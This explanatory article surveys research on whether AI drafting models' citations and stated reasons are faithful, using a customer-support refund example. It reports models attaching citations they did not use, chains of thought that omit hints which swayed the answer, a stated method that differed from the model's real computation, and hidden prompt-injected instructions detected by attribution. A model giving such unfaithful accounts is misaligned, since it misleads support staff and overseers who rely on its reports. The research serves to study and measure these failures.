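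One side experiment suggests that support agents do not choose drafts mainly for their sources. Training the model on the drafts that agents preferred raised its helpfulness score from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered its citation score from 0.123 to 0.109. When Zhao and colleagues trained it only on preferred drafts that agents had also adopted, the citation score rose to 0.137, though helpfulness fell back to 0.718. A company that trains its drafting model only on agents' preferences could make its replies more appealing but their citations worse.

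The pilot's method would be too slow for a live chat, because each of the four judgments took a median of one to two minutes. Most of them can wait until the conversation is over, but support agents identified missing sources more reliably while they were still working on the case. In a separate comparison of about 2,000 cases, reviewers agreed with 76.5% of the judgments agents made about missing sources during the case and 63.9% of those they made afterwards.

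### Correct citations that the model did not use

Support checkers and overlap scores evaluate whether a citation is correct, meaning that the cited passage supports the statement. They don't evaluate whether it is faithful. Wallat and colleagues define a citation as faithful if the passage was in the model's input, supports the statement, and causally affected it. A correct citation meets the first two conditions but may fail the third, because the model may have produced the statement without using the passage.

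Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that fact. The reader sees the same answer and citation whether the model took the answer from the document or produced it from what it learned in training and then attached a matching document. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalization.

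The model could have written the headphones draft this way, taking "30" from memory and citing passage A because it contains the same number. This makes no difference to the customer in the chat, but if the store shortened the period in passage A to 21 days, a model that relied on memory might still draft replies that offer 30 days and cite the revised article.

### Planting words to see whether the citation moves

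Wallat and colleagues reasoned that if a citation is faithful, adding irrelevant text elsewhere should not change it. They turned this into a test with three steps:

1. The model answers a question from several passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a few words from a cited statement and add them to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answers again from the altered passages, and the researchers check whether it now cites the passage with the planted words.

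The test used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to answer from documents with citations. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia. When the words went into a random document, the model cited it in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for relevant documents the model had not cited before, and 55% for documents it had already cited for something else.

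These rates have no baseline. A model might have cited the altered passage even without the planted words, and the test would have counted that as post-rationalization. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test in September 2026 with the missing control. They ran the model on the same passages without the planted words and subtracted:

attributable rate = (share citing the passage with planted words) − (share citing it without them)

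Khan and Bhuyan's main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It received five passages and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. In one case it correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*, and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, even though the article on Ledger was still in its input.

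The table shows how often the main model cited the altered passage. In the middle columns, the model had not originally cited that passage for the sentence. In the last two columns, it had already cited the passage for another sentence, and the figures include any citation of it in the new answer.

| Dataset | Uncited passage, words planted | Uncited passage, nothing planted | Already cited passage, words planted | Already cited passage, nothing planted |
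|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 0% | 84.1% | 100% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 0% | 78.9% | 100% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 0% | 82.0% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 0% | 89.6% | 100% |

The zeros follow from the design. Khan and Bhuyan had the model always pick its most likely token, so removing the planted words restores both the original input and the original answer. The rates of 14.0%, 9.1%, 14.8% and 2.9% are therefore entirely due to the planting.

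The much higher rates of 79% to 90% are an artifact of how Khan and Bhuyan selected the passages. They chose passages the model already cited, so the citation rate was 100% without planting, and planting lowered it by 10 to 21 percentage points. When they counted only citations attached to the sentence they had copied from, they did find an effect of 11 to 20 points, but only RAGTruth had enough questions for a dependable estimate.

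The control does not explain why Command R+ reached 57% on relevant but uncited documents when the smaller model reached 14.0% on questions from the same collection. Wallat and colleagues counted only answers in which the original statement reappeared, while Khan and Bhuyan counted all answers. In the later study, the copied words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when nothing was planted. Counting only answers with reappearing words would raise the 14.0% to about 23% at most, so much of the gap must come from other differences, such as the model, the prompt or the rule of one citation per sentence.

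Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether training a model to answer correctly makes its citations more faithful. They used three models that other researchers had developed from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards desired outputs. None cited more faithfully than the original. Two were statistically indistinguishable from it, and the third, R-Search, was 3.0 percentage points worse on RAGTruth. The experiment would probably have detected a change of 7 points but could have missed a smaller one. The result is not surprising, because the reward depended mainly on whether the final answer was right and not on which passage the model cited. However, the three models normally run their own searches, and in this test they had to work with passages that Khan and Bhuyan supplied.

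The meaning of the moved citations is less certain. Once the plot summary contains the words "Heath Ledger plays the", citing it is partly justified for a model that follows the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and have not checked by hand how many cases it might explain. The test also doesn't show where the answer came from. The model may have taken the name from the article on Ledger and then attached the wrong marker. The test does establish that shared wording can determine a citation. This agrees with evidence in *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) that Llama-3.1-8B relies on shortcuts such as matching names.

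### From encyclopedia questions to support work

Neither planting experiment used support conversations, where the rates could be lower or higher. They could be lower because a model is more likely to need the passages. The name of the actor who played the Joker probably appears many times in a model's training data, so the model can answer without them. One bank's procedure for disputing a card payment is much less likely to appear there, so the model would have to take the steps from the bank's own articles. The rates could be higher because many company rules, such as a 30-day return period, resemble those of other companies, and a model could supply them from memory. Support articles also repeat each other's wording, so a model that matches words has more chances to cite the wrong one.

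The evidence does not settle when models rely on memory rather than the text they are given. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a conference keynote, reports that models tended to rely on the supplied text in fact-checking tasks, where it often contradicted their memory, and more on memory for common-sense questions. It also notes that many experiments use artificial texts and conflicts that rarely occur in real searches.

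Khan and Bhuyan found a rate two to five times lower on RAGTruth, which consists of ordinary web text, than on the Wikipedia datasets. RAGTruth's answers were also longer, and they could not tell which difference explained the lower rate. They advise against treating a rate from one dataset as a property of the model.

Larger models might do better, but the available evidence is thin. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on legal tasks, including one close to policy work: deciding whether a confidentiality agreement contains a particular obligation. They replaced the obligation in the question with an unrelated one and checked whether the verdict changed. The verdict changed in only 43.3% to 50.0% of the contract cases, although the models usually named the right obligation. These low rates may not indicate unfaithfulness,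 because half of the sampled cases had "no" as the correct answer to begin with, and "no" may often be correct for an unrelated obligation too. A model that read every contract perfectly could have scored about the same. Buchmann and Gurevych's results are more encouraging for large models, which usually found the right passage to cite. Some of the documents described invented people and events that no model could remember. However, these results measure the correctness of citations, not their faithfulness.

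A company can run the planting test on its own system instead of extrapolating from Wikipedia. It only needs to be able to edit the passages and rerun the drafting model, and Khan and Bhuyan ran their whole study on free computing time. An engineer at the headphones store could copy "return them within 30" into passage C, which is about deliveries, and see whether the citation moves there. Because outputs vary, she would also need to repeat the unaltered run many times to measure how often the citation moves without the edit. Removing a passage and rerunning the model is a more direct test of whether the draft depended on it.

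### What a correct citation leaves out

The headphones draft would be wrong even if its citation were perfectly faithful. If the model did take "30 days" from passage A and cite that passage, the citation would be accurate, but the customer would still receive a promise that the store's policy forbids. The mistake was ignoring passage B, and citations don't show which passages the model ignored.

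Measures of support also fail to detect omissions, because a reply can leave out the most important information even when every sentence in it is supported. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) reports that fewer than 0.1% of the full system's replies contained a claim missing from the retrieved articles, compared with 4.8% to 6.2% for simpler versions. The completeness score, which reflects how much of the relevant article content a reply covers, was 87.8%.

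*SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark in which models apply written policies, found that exceptions were the main source of error for most models once the policies contained them. Models often failed to revise a first judgment when an exception applied. They also applied exceptions too readily, after seeing one phrase that seemed to fit. These errors could lead the headphones store to refund an opened box one day and refuse to refund a sealed one the next.

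The log can partly compensate because it contains the passages that the search returned but the draft did not cite. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) suggests that these passages deserve attention. In that study, experts listed the statements that a good answer must include. When the search had found evidence for a required statement and GPT-4o cited it, the share of such statements included in its answers rose from 63.7% without the search to 66.8% with it. When the search had found the evidence but GPT-4o did not cite it, the share fell from 63.2% to 58.8%. Uncited passages are often irrelevant, as passage C is here, but an entry such as "Found, not cited: opened audio products, 14 days" would show the support agent the missing rule. The software can produce this entry without inferring how the model wrote the draft.

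### What a citation entitles the support agent to believe

A support agent who opens the citation and reads passage A can believe that the store accepts unused items for 30 days, because she has read the rule herself. The citation saves her from having to search for it. If she sees only a title or a marker, she knows only that the software connected the sentence with an article, which may or may not support it. A checker's approval makes support more likely, and is most useful for plain facts such as a delivery time and least useful for promises that depend on conditions.

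Before she offers the refund, she still has to confirm that the customer meets those conditions and that no narrower rule takes precedence. If she finds passage B and reports the faulty draft, she can say that the search returned that passage and the draft did not cite it. She cannot tell from the citation whether the model took "30 days" from passage A.

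## Testing which passages changed the draft

An engineer who can rerun the model can test whether passage A affected the headphones draft. She removes the passage from the model's input, leaves everything else unchanged, and measures how much less likely the model is to write the same draft. Repeating this for every passage estimates how much each one contributed. Researchers call this context attribution. It tests the causal part of citation faithfulness and also covers passages the draft never cites.

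### Removing one passage at a time

The engineer gives the model the existing draft and records the probability of each token, instead of having the model write a new reply. New replies vary from run to run, but the same draft and input give practically the same probabilities every time, so one run per passage is enough. Scoring the draft is also faster than writing a new one, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once.

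The probability of a whole draft is usually tiny, so researchers work with its logarithm. A log-probability of 0 would mean that the model was certain to write exactly this draft, and lower values mean that the draft was less likely. The attribution of a passage is the difference between two scores:

attribution = log P(draft, given the question and all passages) − log P(draft, given the question and all passages except this one)

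The scores for the headphones draft in this table are invented.

| Passages in the input | Log-probability of the draft | Attribution of the missing passage |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | −4.0 | |
| B and C | −9.0 | A: 5.0 |
| A and C | −3.5 | B: −0.5 |
| A and B | −4.1 | C: 0.1 |

The 5.0 for passage A means the draft is about 148 times as likely with the passage as without it (e to the power 5). The −0.5 for passage B means the draft would be about 1.6 times as likely without the passage. The 14-day rule therefore pushed the model away from promising 30 days, but too weakly to change the outcome. The 0.1 for passage C means the passage about delivery times made the draft only about 10% more likely. A difference that small may have nothing to do with delivery times, since any change to the input can shift the probabilities a little.

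Sorting the passages by score puts B last, so a panel that showed only the top passage would leave out the one rule the support agent needs, as the citation does. B's negative score may be a clue to the conflict, but it measures an effect on the model, and a passage can make a draft less likely without contradicting it.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where a model misreads a passage. A search for supporting passages may then find nothing, but a removal test should identify the passage the model misread. A high score for passage A therefore does not mean that the passage justifies the refund.

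The engineer can also score one phrase, such as "30 days", given the words before it, but this can miss indirect effects. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a response gives a man's birth year as 1990 in one sentence and his age as 34 in the next. The age depends on the passage with his birth year, but removing that passage may hardly affect the second sentence's score, because the first sentence still contains the year. If the headphones draft read "You are within our 30-day period. We can offer a full refund", passage A could get a low score for the refund sentence for the same reason.

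Deleting text can also change the meaning of what remains. Suppose passage B read "Opened audio products have a shorter limit. It is 14 days." Without its first sentence, the second would seem to give the limit for all products. Removing whole passages mostly avoids this problem.

### Methods for longer inputs

Testing three passages takes only three extra runs, but testing individual sentences can take many more, since the passages for one question may contain 50 or 100 sentences. Researchers have developed several ways to reduce the number of runs or learn more from each one.

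ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced, removes many sentences at once:

1. The software creates 32 versions of the input. In each version, it keeps or removes every sentence at random, with equal probability.
2. The model scores the original draft with each version.
3. The software fits a formula that predicts the score from the sentences present:

predicted score = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

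Here d is the number of sentences, b is a constant, and each v is 1 if the sentence is present and 0 if it is missing. The weight w is the sentence's attribution. (The score is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the draft's probability. For an unlikely text this is almost the same as the log-probability.)

The fitting procedure, called LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets many weights to zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. The number of runs needed grows with the number of sentences that matter, but only slowly with the total number of sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences. The three headphones passages have only eight possible combinations, so the engineer could test them all.

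In tests with two models, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat several alternatives, including removing one sentence at a time. Another common measure is how well the scores predict the effects of further random removals. A correlation of 1 means the scores rank the effects perfectly. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) obtained correlations of 0.77 to 0.97 for ContextCite with three models on three datasets. They point out that this measure favours ContextCite because ContextCite also learns its weights from random removals.

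ContextCite requires about 32 times as much computation as writing the reply. A company with enough hardware could do the runs in parallel and finish them while the support agent reads. Few companies would want to use that much computation on every greeting and delivery update, so ContextCite is best suited to explanations that a support agent requests. Engineers can also use it to find malicious text. When researchers hid instructions to the model in a passage, ContextCite ranked that text as the most influential more than 95% of the time.

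*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) avoids repeated runs by using numbers the model has already computed. A language model contains many attention heads, components that weight each earlier token when the model computes the next one. Averaging these weights gives good attributions for some models and poor ones for others, because only some heads give weight to the relevant facts. The paper's method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head. This training happens once per model and takes 64,000 runs (2,000 examples with 32 random removals each). AT2 then scores a passage by multiplying the attention it received from each head by that head's learned coefficient and adding up the results.

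Scoring a new draft then takes less than half as long as a single run. In tests on two small models, AT2 was about as accurate as fitting a separate formula for each text to the results of many removals. It worked about as well when trained on general examples as when trained on examples of the task itself, so a company might not need to collect thousands of its own support conversations. AT2 is fast enough to finish before the draft appears, but it requires full access to the model.

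Another weakness of AT2 is that, in the headphones example, it could give passage B a high score for a sentence that the passage made less likely. Attention contributes to the probabilities of all the likely next tokens, including those the software doesn't pick. If "30" and "14" are both likely, the model probably attends to both passages.

*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for companies without such access. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler must divide a limited number of plays between trying new slot machines and returning to promising ones. The software starts with a rough estimate of each sentence's weight and of how uncertain that estimate is. It draws a random weight for each sentence from the plausible range, keeps the sentences with positive weights, and has the model score the draft using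 only those. It then updates its estimates and repeats, gradually spending more runs on combinations that seem to matter.

Pan and colleagues report that the bandit method needs up to 30% fewer runs than existing methods to produce attributions of the same or better quality. With 40 runs on questions that require several documents, its top-ranked sentence was one that people had marked as evidence in 78% of cases, compared with 68% for SHAP, an older method that also scores random combinations. The advantage shrinks with more runs, and SHAP was slightly ahead on some measures at 100 runs. The bandit method needs only the probabilities of the draft's own tokens, which many commercial interfaces provide. ContextCite's official software needs the model's full output, so Pan and colleagues had to run it on their own server.

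The bandit method has to do its runs one after another, since each choice depends on earlier results. With 100 runs it took an average of 33.9 seconds per question, or about a third of a second per run. Forty runs would take about 14 seconds, which is close to the limit for a careful reader and too slow for a hurried one, so the method suits requests and email. At the same speed, removing the three headphones passages one by one would take about a second, although a larger model would be slower.

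| Method | Runs per draft | Access needed | Reported accuracy | When it could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One passage at a time | One per passage | Probabilities of the draft's tokens | Exact for the removal of a single passage | While the support agent reads |
| ContextCite | 32, in parallel | Full output probabilities for the official software | Correlation of 0.77 to 0.97 with the effects of removals | On request |
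| AT2 | Less than half a run, after 64,000 for training | Internal activity | About the same as fitting a formula to many removals | Before the draft appears |
| Bandit search | 20 to 60, in sequence | Probabilities of the draft's tokens | Top sentence was marked evidence in 78% of cases | On request |

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, remove one sentence at a time and measure how far the probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary, not only the draft's own, shift at each position in the draft. On questions that require several documents, their method was on average about 10.7% more accurate than the alternatives at finding the sentence that contained the evidence. Its scores are never negative, so they don't show the direction of a shift. Removing passage B would shift probability from "14" to "30", but the method would record only that a shift occurred.

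### When the model already knows the fact

All these tests assume that a draft becomes less likely without a passage it depends on. That assumption can fail if the model learned the same fact in training, as it may well have with a common 30-day return period. Suppose the log-probability without passage A is −4.6 instead of −9.0. The attribution falls from 5.0 to 0.6, which means the draft is only 1.8 times as likely with the passage as without it, even though the draft is the same and passage A still contains the 30-day rule.

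An engineer who saw only the 0.6 could not tell whether the passage was irrelevant or the model had already learned its contents. To test this, Trinh and colleagues controlled what three open models had learned by training them further on a set of cybersecurity texts. After this training, one model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions without any passages rose from 42.2% to 76.6%, and another's rose from 53.8% to 96.8%. Their dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 questions, each with three passages from the training texts and three from texts left out of the training.

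Trinh and colleagues then applied four attribution methods, including ContextCite, and used four measures. The base-model score shows whether a method finds useful passages before the model's extra training. A model benefits from having all the passages, and the score combines the share of that benefit the model keeps with only the top-ranked passages (utility) and the share it loses without them (removal impact).

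base-model score = √(utility × removal impact)

For example, suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly with no passages and 80% with all of them. If it answers 60% with only the top passage, the utility is 20/40 = 0.5. If it answers 70% with every passage except that one, the removal impact is 10/40 = 0.25. The base-model score is then √0.125, or about 0.35.

The consistency score compares a method's ranking of the passages before and after the extra training, giving the most weight to the top ranks. The preservation score is the harmonic mean of the base-model and consistency scores, so it is high only if both are. Source separation is the share of passages that a method correctly sorts into known and new; guessing would score 0.5.

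| Measure | Range of results | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model score | 0.13 to 0.70 | 1 |
| Consistency | 0.34 to 0.56 | 1 |
| Preservation | 0.20 to 0.48 | 1 |
| Source separation | About 0.5, at most 0.52 | 1 |

The consistency scores are even worse than they look, because two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.3 on average. Attributions from the three methods that use the probability of the response, including ContextCite, also shifted towards lower values after training, as in the reworked headphones example.

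Whether these results count as failures depends on what the score is for. Trinh and colleagues argue that a passage that contains the necessary knowledge should keep its score even if the model has learned the same thing. But if a model no longer needs a passage, a low score correctly reflects that removing it makes little difference. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had already noted this behaviour and described it as unintuitive, not as an error. The danger is that someone who is shown a low score will take it to mean the passage is irrelevant.

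Trinh and colleagues do not report how much the rankings would change after training on unrelated texts, so some of the inconsistency may have other causes. The source separation test also requires a distinction the methods were not designed to make, and researchers had to add rules to turn each score into a label.

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) independently reached a similar result by changing facts instead of removing them. The study replaced a value, usually a date, with a false one everywhere in the passages and ran the model again. The model had taken the value from the passages if its new answer contained the false one, and from memory if it repeated the original. Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the values came from memory. The rate was generally higher for larger models of the same family, and it rose when the false date was further from the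 true one.

Abbas and colleagues then checked whether attribution scores could separate the two groups without changing the passages. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, removing one passage at a time scored only 0.541 to 0.667. Comparing the probability of the disputed token with and without all the passages did better, averaging 0.79. They still consider this too inaccurate to act on, because it shows what information the model had, not what it used.

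The headphones store may need to test both removing a passage and changing it, because the results can differ. Without passage A, the model might still write "30" from memory, so the passage would get a low attribution score. But if the engineer changes the passage to 45 days and the new draft offers 45, the passage does control the number whenever it is present. The store can learn from this second test whether editing the article would change future drafts, which it could not learn from a removal score of 0.6. But the new draft can be harder to interpret. In about a quarter of cases, the largest model that Abbas and colleagues tested gave the altered value but also stated the one it had learned and objected to the source.

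### When two passages contain the same rule

A passage can also get a low score because another one repeats it. Suppose the search returns a fourth passage, D, from a list of common questions, which also gives the 30-day rule. With all four passages, the draft's log-probability is −4.0. It falls to only −4.1 if only A or only D is removed, because the other still contains the rule, but to −9.0 if both are removed. Removing one passage at a time would therefore give A and D scores of only 0.1 each, although removing both lowers the log-probability by 5.0.

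Random removals handle this better, since some versions of the input lack both passages. On average, the log-probability is −4.05 when A is present and −6.55 when it is missing. Without the LASSO penalty, ContextCite would therefore give A and D scores of 2.5 each. These scores correctly show that the rule mattered, but they wrongly predict that removing A alone would lower the log-probability by 2.5. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their formula to be least reliable when many sources repeat the same information. They suggest setting aside a few removals to check its predictions.

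Trinh and colleagues' results suggest that such overlap is common, at least in their dataset. For their largest model before the extra training, keeping only ContextCite's top passage preserved 57% of the benefit of all six, but removing it reduced that benefit by only 7%. The other passages could evidently replace most of what it contributed. Support articles often repeat each other too, so drafting tools probably face the same problem. One remedy is to group passages that state the same rule, remove them together, and give the group a single score.

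### Sentences that a score can justify

Support agents would see a sentence interpreting the log-probabilities rather than the numbers themselves. The wording has to stay close to what the experiment measured, which was how much removing a passage changed the probability of one particular draft. The total effect tends to grow with the length of the draft, so no single threshold for a large effect works for every reply.

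| Result | Accurate sentence | Sentence that overstates it |
|---|---|---|
| Passage A: 5.0 | "Passage A strongly influenced this draft." | "Passage A confirms this draft." |
| Passage A: 5.0 | "This draft would be much less likely without passage A." | "The model took '30 days' from passage A." |
| Passage B: −0.5 | "Passage B made this draft slightly less likely." | "The model considered the 14-day rule and found that it did not apply." |
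| Passage C: 0.1 | "Removing passage C made almost no difference to this draft." | "Passage C is irrelevant to the customer's question." |
| Passage A: 0.6, in the reworked example | "Removing passage A made little difference to this draft." | "The model did not use passage A." |

The 5.0 doesn't support the claim that the model took "30 days" from passage A, because it applies to the whole draft. The passage may have raised the probability of other words, such as "return", more than it raised the probability of the number. To support the claim, the engineer would have to score the number separately, or change it in the passage and check whether the number in the draft changes too.

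Low scores for every passage are the hardest result to describe. Li and colleagues propose reporting that the model used no passage, reasoning that it must have answered from its training or received only irrelevant passages. But the scores could also be low because two passages contain the same rule, or because a passage repeats information from the model's training. The message "No single passage had a strong effect on this draft" would be accurate in all these cases.

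## Asking the model for its reasons

The simplest way to get an explanation in words is to ask the drafting model for one. Support agents can read its stated reasons immediately, whereas an attribution score has to be interpreted carefully. For the headphones draft, the model might write, "The customer is within the 30-day return period (passage A)." This explanation is plausible, and researchers have tested for several years whether such explanations are also faithful. Their results conflict, partly because some researchers check whether the reasons mention a known cause, while others measure whether the reasons help someone predict the model's next answer.

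### Reasons written before and after the draft

After the model drafts a reply, the software can send the draft back and ask for a reason. The reason may not match how the model produced the draft. For example, when Claude was asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school, but it had computed the sum differently.

A chain of thought comes before the draft and can affect it. If the chain contains "opened audio: 14 days", those words are part of the input when the model writes the sentence about the refund.

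Many vendors hide the model's chain of thought and offer a summary instead. AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide to running Claude models on Amazon's cloud, refers to a separate summarizer model and warns that the summarizer's prompt may change. The summaries could therefore change even if the drafting model stayed the same.

These texts also take different amounts of time to produce. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens per second (an invented figure). A 30-word justification would take about half a second, while the support agent reads the draft. A chain delays the draft itself. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave exam questions to 12 models with published weights. Their median chain lengths ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens, which would take 8 to 38 seconds at the same speed. Support questions may need shorter chains, and Anthropic's *Steering thinking* offers developers a sample instruction that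 reserves thinking for problems where it clearly improves the answer. A summary can add a further delay. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, JD42 reported that replies took one or two seconds longer after a switch from concise to detailed summaries.

Reading takes even longer. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that one model family's reasoning chains averaged 722 words, while the explanations in its visible answers averaged 135. At 238 words per minute, a support agent would need about three minutes to read the chain and 34 seconds to read the explanation. Both are too long for a live chat, so the software has to request a much shorter explanation.

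Current commercial models rarely expose their full chain of thought. Anthropic returns at most a summary of Claude's reasoning, and many of its models omit even that by default, although customers pay for the hidden reasoning either way. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says that its models reason internally before they respond, and *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* notes that its hosted models do not offer the raw version. Vercel, which gives developers access to models from several vendors, documents an option for reasoning summaries with OpenAI models such as GPT-6 Astra.

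Models with published weights, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and DeepSeek-R1, expose the raw chain of thought. A store that uses a hosted model can usually show its staff only a summary or a justification, so the many experiments on raw chains of thought apply indirectly to what its staff see.

### Slipping in a hint

The best-known test of stated reasons plants a cause and checks whether the model mentions it. Young's version has four steps:

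1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The researcher adds a hint that favours a wrong option, such as a sentence attributing that option to a Stanford professor, and the model answers again.
3. If the answer changes to the hinted option, the researcher counts it as influenced.
4. For influenced answers only, a second model reads the chain and decides whether it credits the hint.

The result is a simple share:

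acknowledgment rate = (influenced answers whose reasons credit the hint) / (all influenced answers)

Some answers may change for reasons other than the hint. With four options, a model that switched its answer at random would pick the hinted one a third of the time. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on a training method, reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint.

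Young recounts the early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that hints, such as an expert's suggested answer, changed models' answers even when the models' chains of thought didn't mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before they answer. Of the times a hint influenced its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

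Later figures are higher. Young used 498 questions and collected 10,276 answers influenced by a hint from the 12 models. In 7,161 of these answers, or 69.7%, the chain of thought cited the hint as a reason for the answer. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little relation to model size.

This increase does not show that models have become more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier score, but Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. The scores also depend heavily on the judge. When Young used keyword rules first and a panel of models for the unclear cases, the overall rate rose to 82.6%, and one model's rate rose from 68.3% to 98.9%. A keyword rule accepts any mention of the professor, while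 the stricter judge checked whether the answer depended on the hint.

Models also acknowledge some types of hint more often than others. With the stricter judge, they credited a leaked answer key in 79.4% of influenced answers but a claim about their own previous answer in only 35.5%. Support conversations often include similar claims. A customer may write "Your colleague already told me I have 30 days", and the draft may rely on that claim while its stated reason cites only passage A.

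An engineer could test this by taking 100 cases in which the model correctly refuses a late return and adding the customer's claim about the colleague to each. Suppose 30 drafts now offer a refund, and the stated reasons for 12 of those mention the claim. The acknowledgment rate is then 12/30, or 40% (these figures are invented). The stated reasons for the other 18 would not show a support agent that the claim had changed the outcome.

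Models acknowledge hints even less often in their visible answers than in their chains of thought. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), searched for hint-related words in 10,506 answers that had followed a hint. The table shows where those words appeared.

| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| In both the chain and the visible answer | 32.4% |
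| Only in the chain | 55.4% |
| Only in the visible answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

The gap is probably exaggerated. Chains are much longer than answers, and some of the keywords, such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", could appear in a chain for unrelated reasons. The models were also told to choose an option, not to list their influences. Still, a support tool that shows only the reason in a model's visible answer could omit information in the chain. These experiments do not show whether a vendor's summary would include it.

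### Whether the chain affects the answer

Mentioning a cause is only part of faithfulness, because a model could write a sensible chain of reasoning and then answer without using it. Jia and Mu (2026) tested this in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* by editing chains that had led to correct answers. They changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. If the new answer was wrong, the model had probably followed the altered step.

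With Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, this happened in 3.9% of continuations on school mathematics, 22.3% on exam questions and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks. On easy problems, the model nearly always reached the right answer despite the false step. That does not prove it ignored its chain, since it may have corrected the error. The researchers could not reliably tell these two cases apart. The share of correct continuations that the judge classified as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the instructions it was given.

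In the headphones example, comparing 20 days with 14 is easy, so the chain of thought may have little effect on that step. It could matter more for deciding which passage applies, which is harder. An engineer could test this by changing "opened" to "unopened" in a chain that leads to a correct refusal and checking whether the model now offers a refund.

Models can also disclose more than they need to. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* describes an experiment in which the hints were puzzles, such as arithmetic expressions.

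This 2026 study covered eleven models. Some could solve a given puzzle only by working through it in writing, which made the hint visible. Even models that could have decoded the hint silently tended to write out their reasoning when they weren't told to conceal it.

A reader who has the full chain still has to find the steps that mattered. In September 2026, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, compared the steps that readers judge important with those that changed the outcome. They had a model continue its chain 50 times from each point and counted how often it reached its original answer:

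effect of a step = (share reaching the original answer when continuing after the step) − (share reaching it when continuing from just before the step)

In one geometry problem, two steps raised the possibility of an error. The first had no effect on the final answer, while the second increased the chance of reaching it from about 52% to 94%. Nothing in their wording made the second look more important.

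The readers in this study were language models, not people. In the main test, only 1.8% of steps had a clear effect of more than 10 percentage points, and the best untrained reader identified them far less accurately than was possible given the noise in the data. Training readers on examples helped, mainly when the answer was wrong. Among the 0.5% of steps that the trained readers ranked highest, 55% to 60% actually mattered when the answer was wrong, compared with 8% to 16% when it was right.

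Du and colleagues studied small models on mathematics problems, and support agents reading about return policies might be better at identifying which steps matter. A step can also be necessary but have no measured effect, if the model would have written something equivalent anyway. Still, the results are a reason not to highlight a step as the "key step" of a chain just because it reads like one.

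The researchers also used their measure to test the effect of a hint. They gave a small model 100 stories about everyday conduct and asked whether each story's author was in the wrong. At least one step changed the likely answer in 58% of the model's chains without a hint but only 15% with one, so the hint had often determined the answer before the chain began.

### Predicting the model's next answer

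Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests are becoming less informative because newer models follow misleading hints less often. They propose testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict how the model will answer a similar question, a property researchers call simulatability.

In their experiment, a model received a short description, such as a patient's age and symptoms, and gave a yes-or-no answer with an explanation. A second model, the predictor, then saw another real case that differed in at most two features. It predicted the first model's answer to that case twice, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

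NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them) / (1 − accuracy without them)

The denominator is the largest improvement possible. For GPT-5.2, the predictors' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, so NSG = 9.55 / 27.5, or about 35%. On balance, the explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no benefit, and a negative value means the explanations made predictions less accurate.

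The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics, and used five predictors. Every model had a positive NSG, from 11% to 37%. The table shows five of the models and the share of explanations that misled all five predictors.

| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | NSG | Misled every predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
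| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
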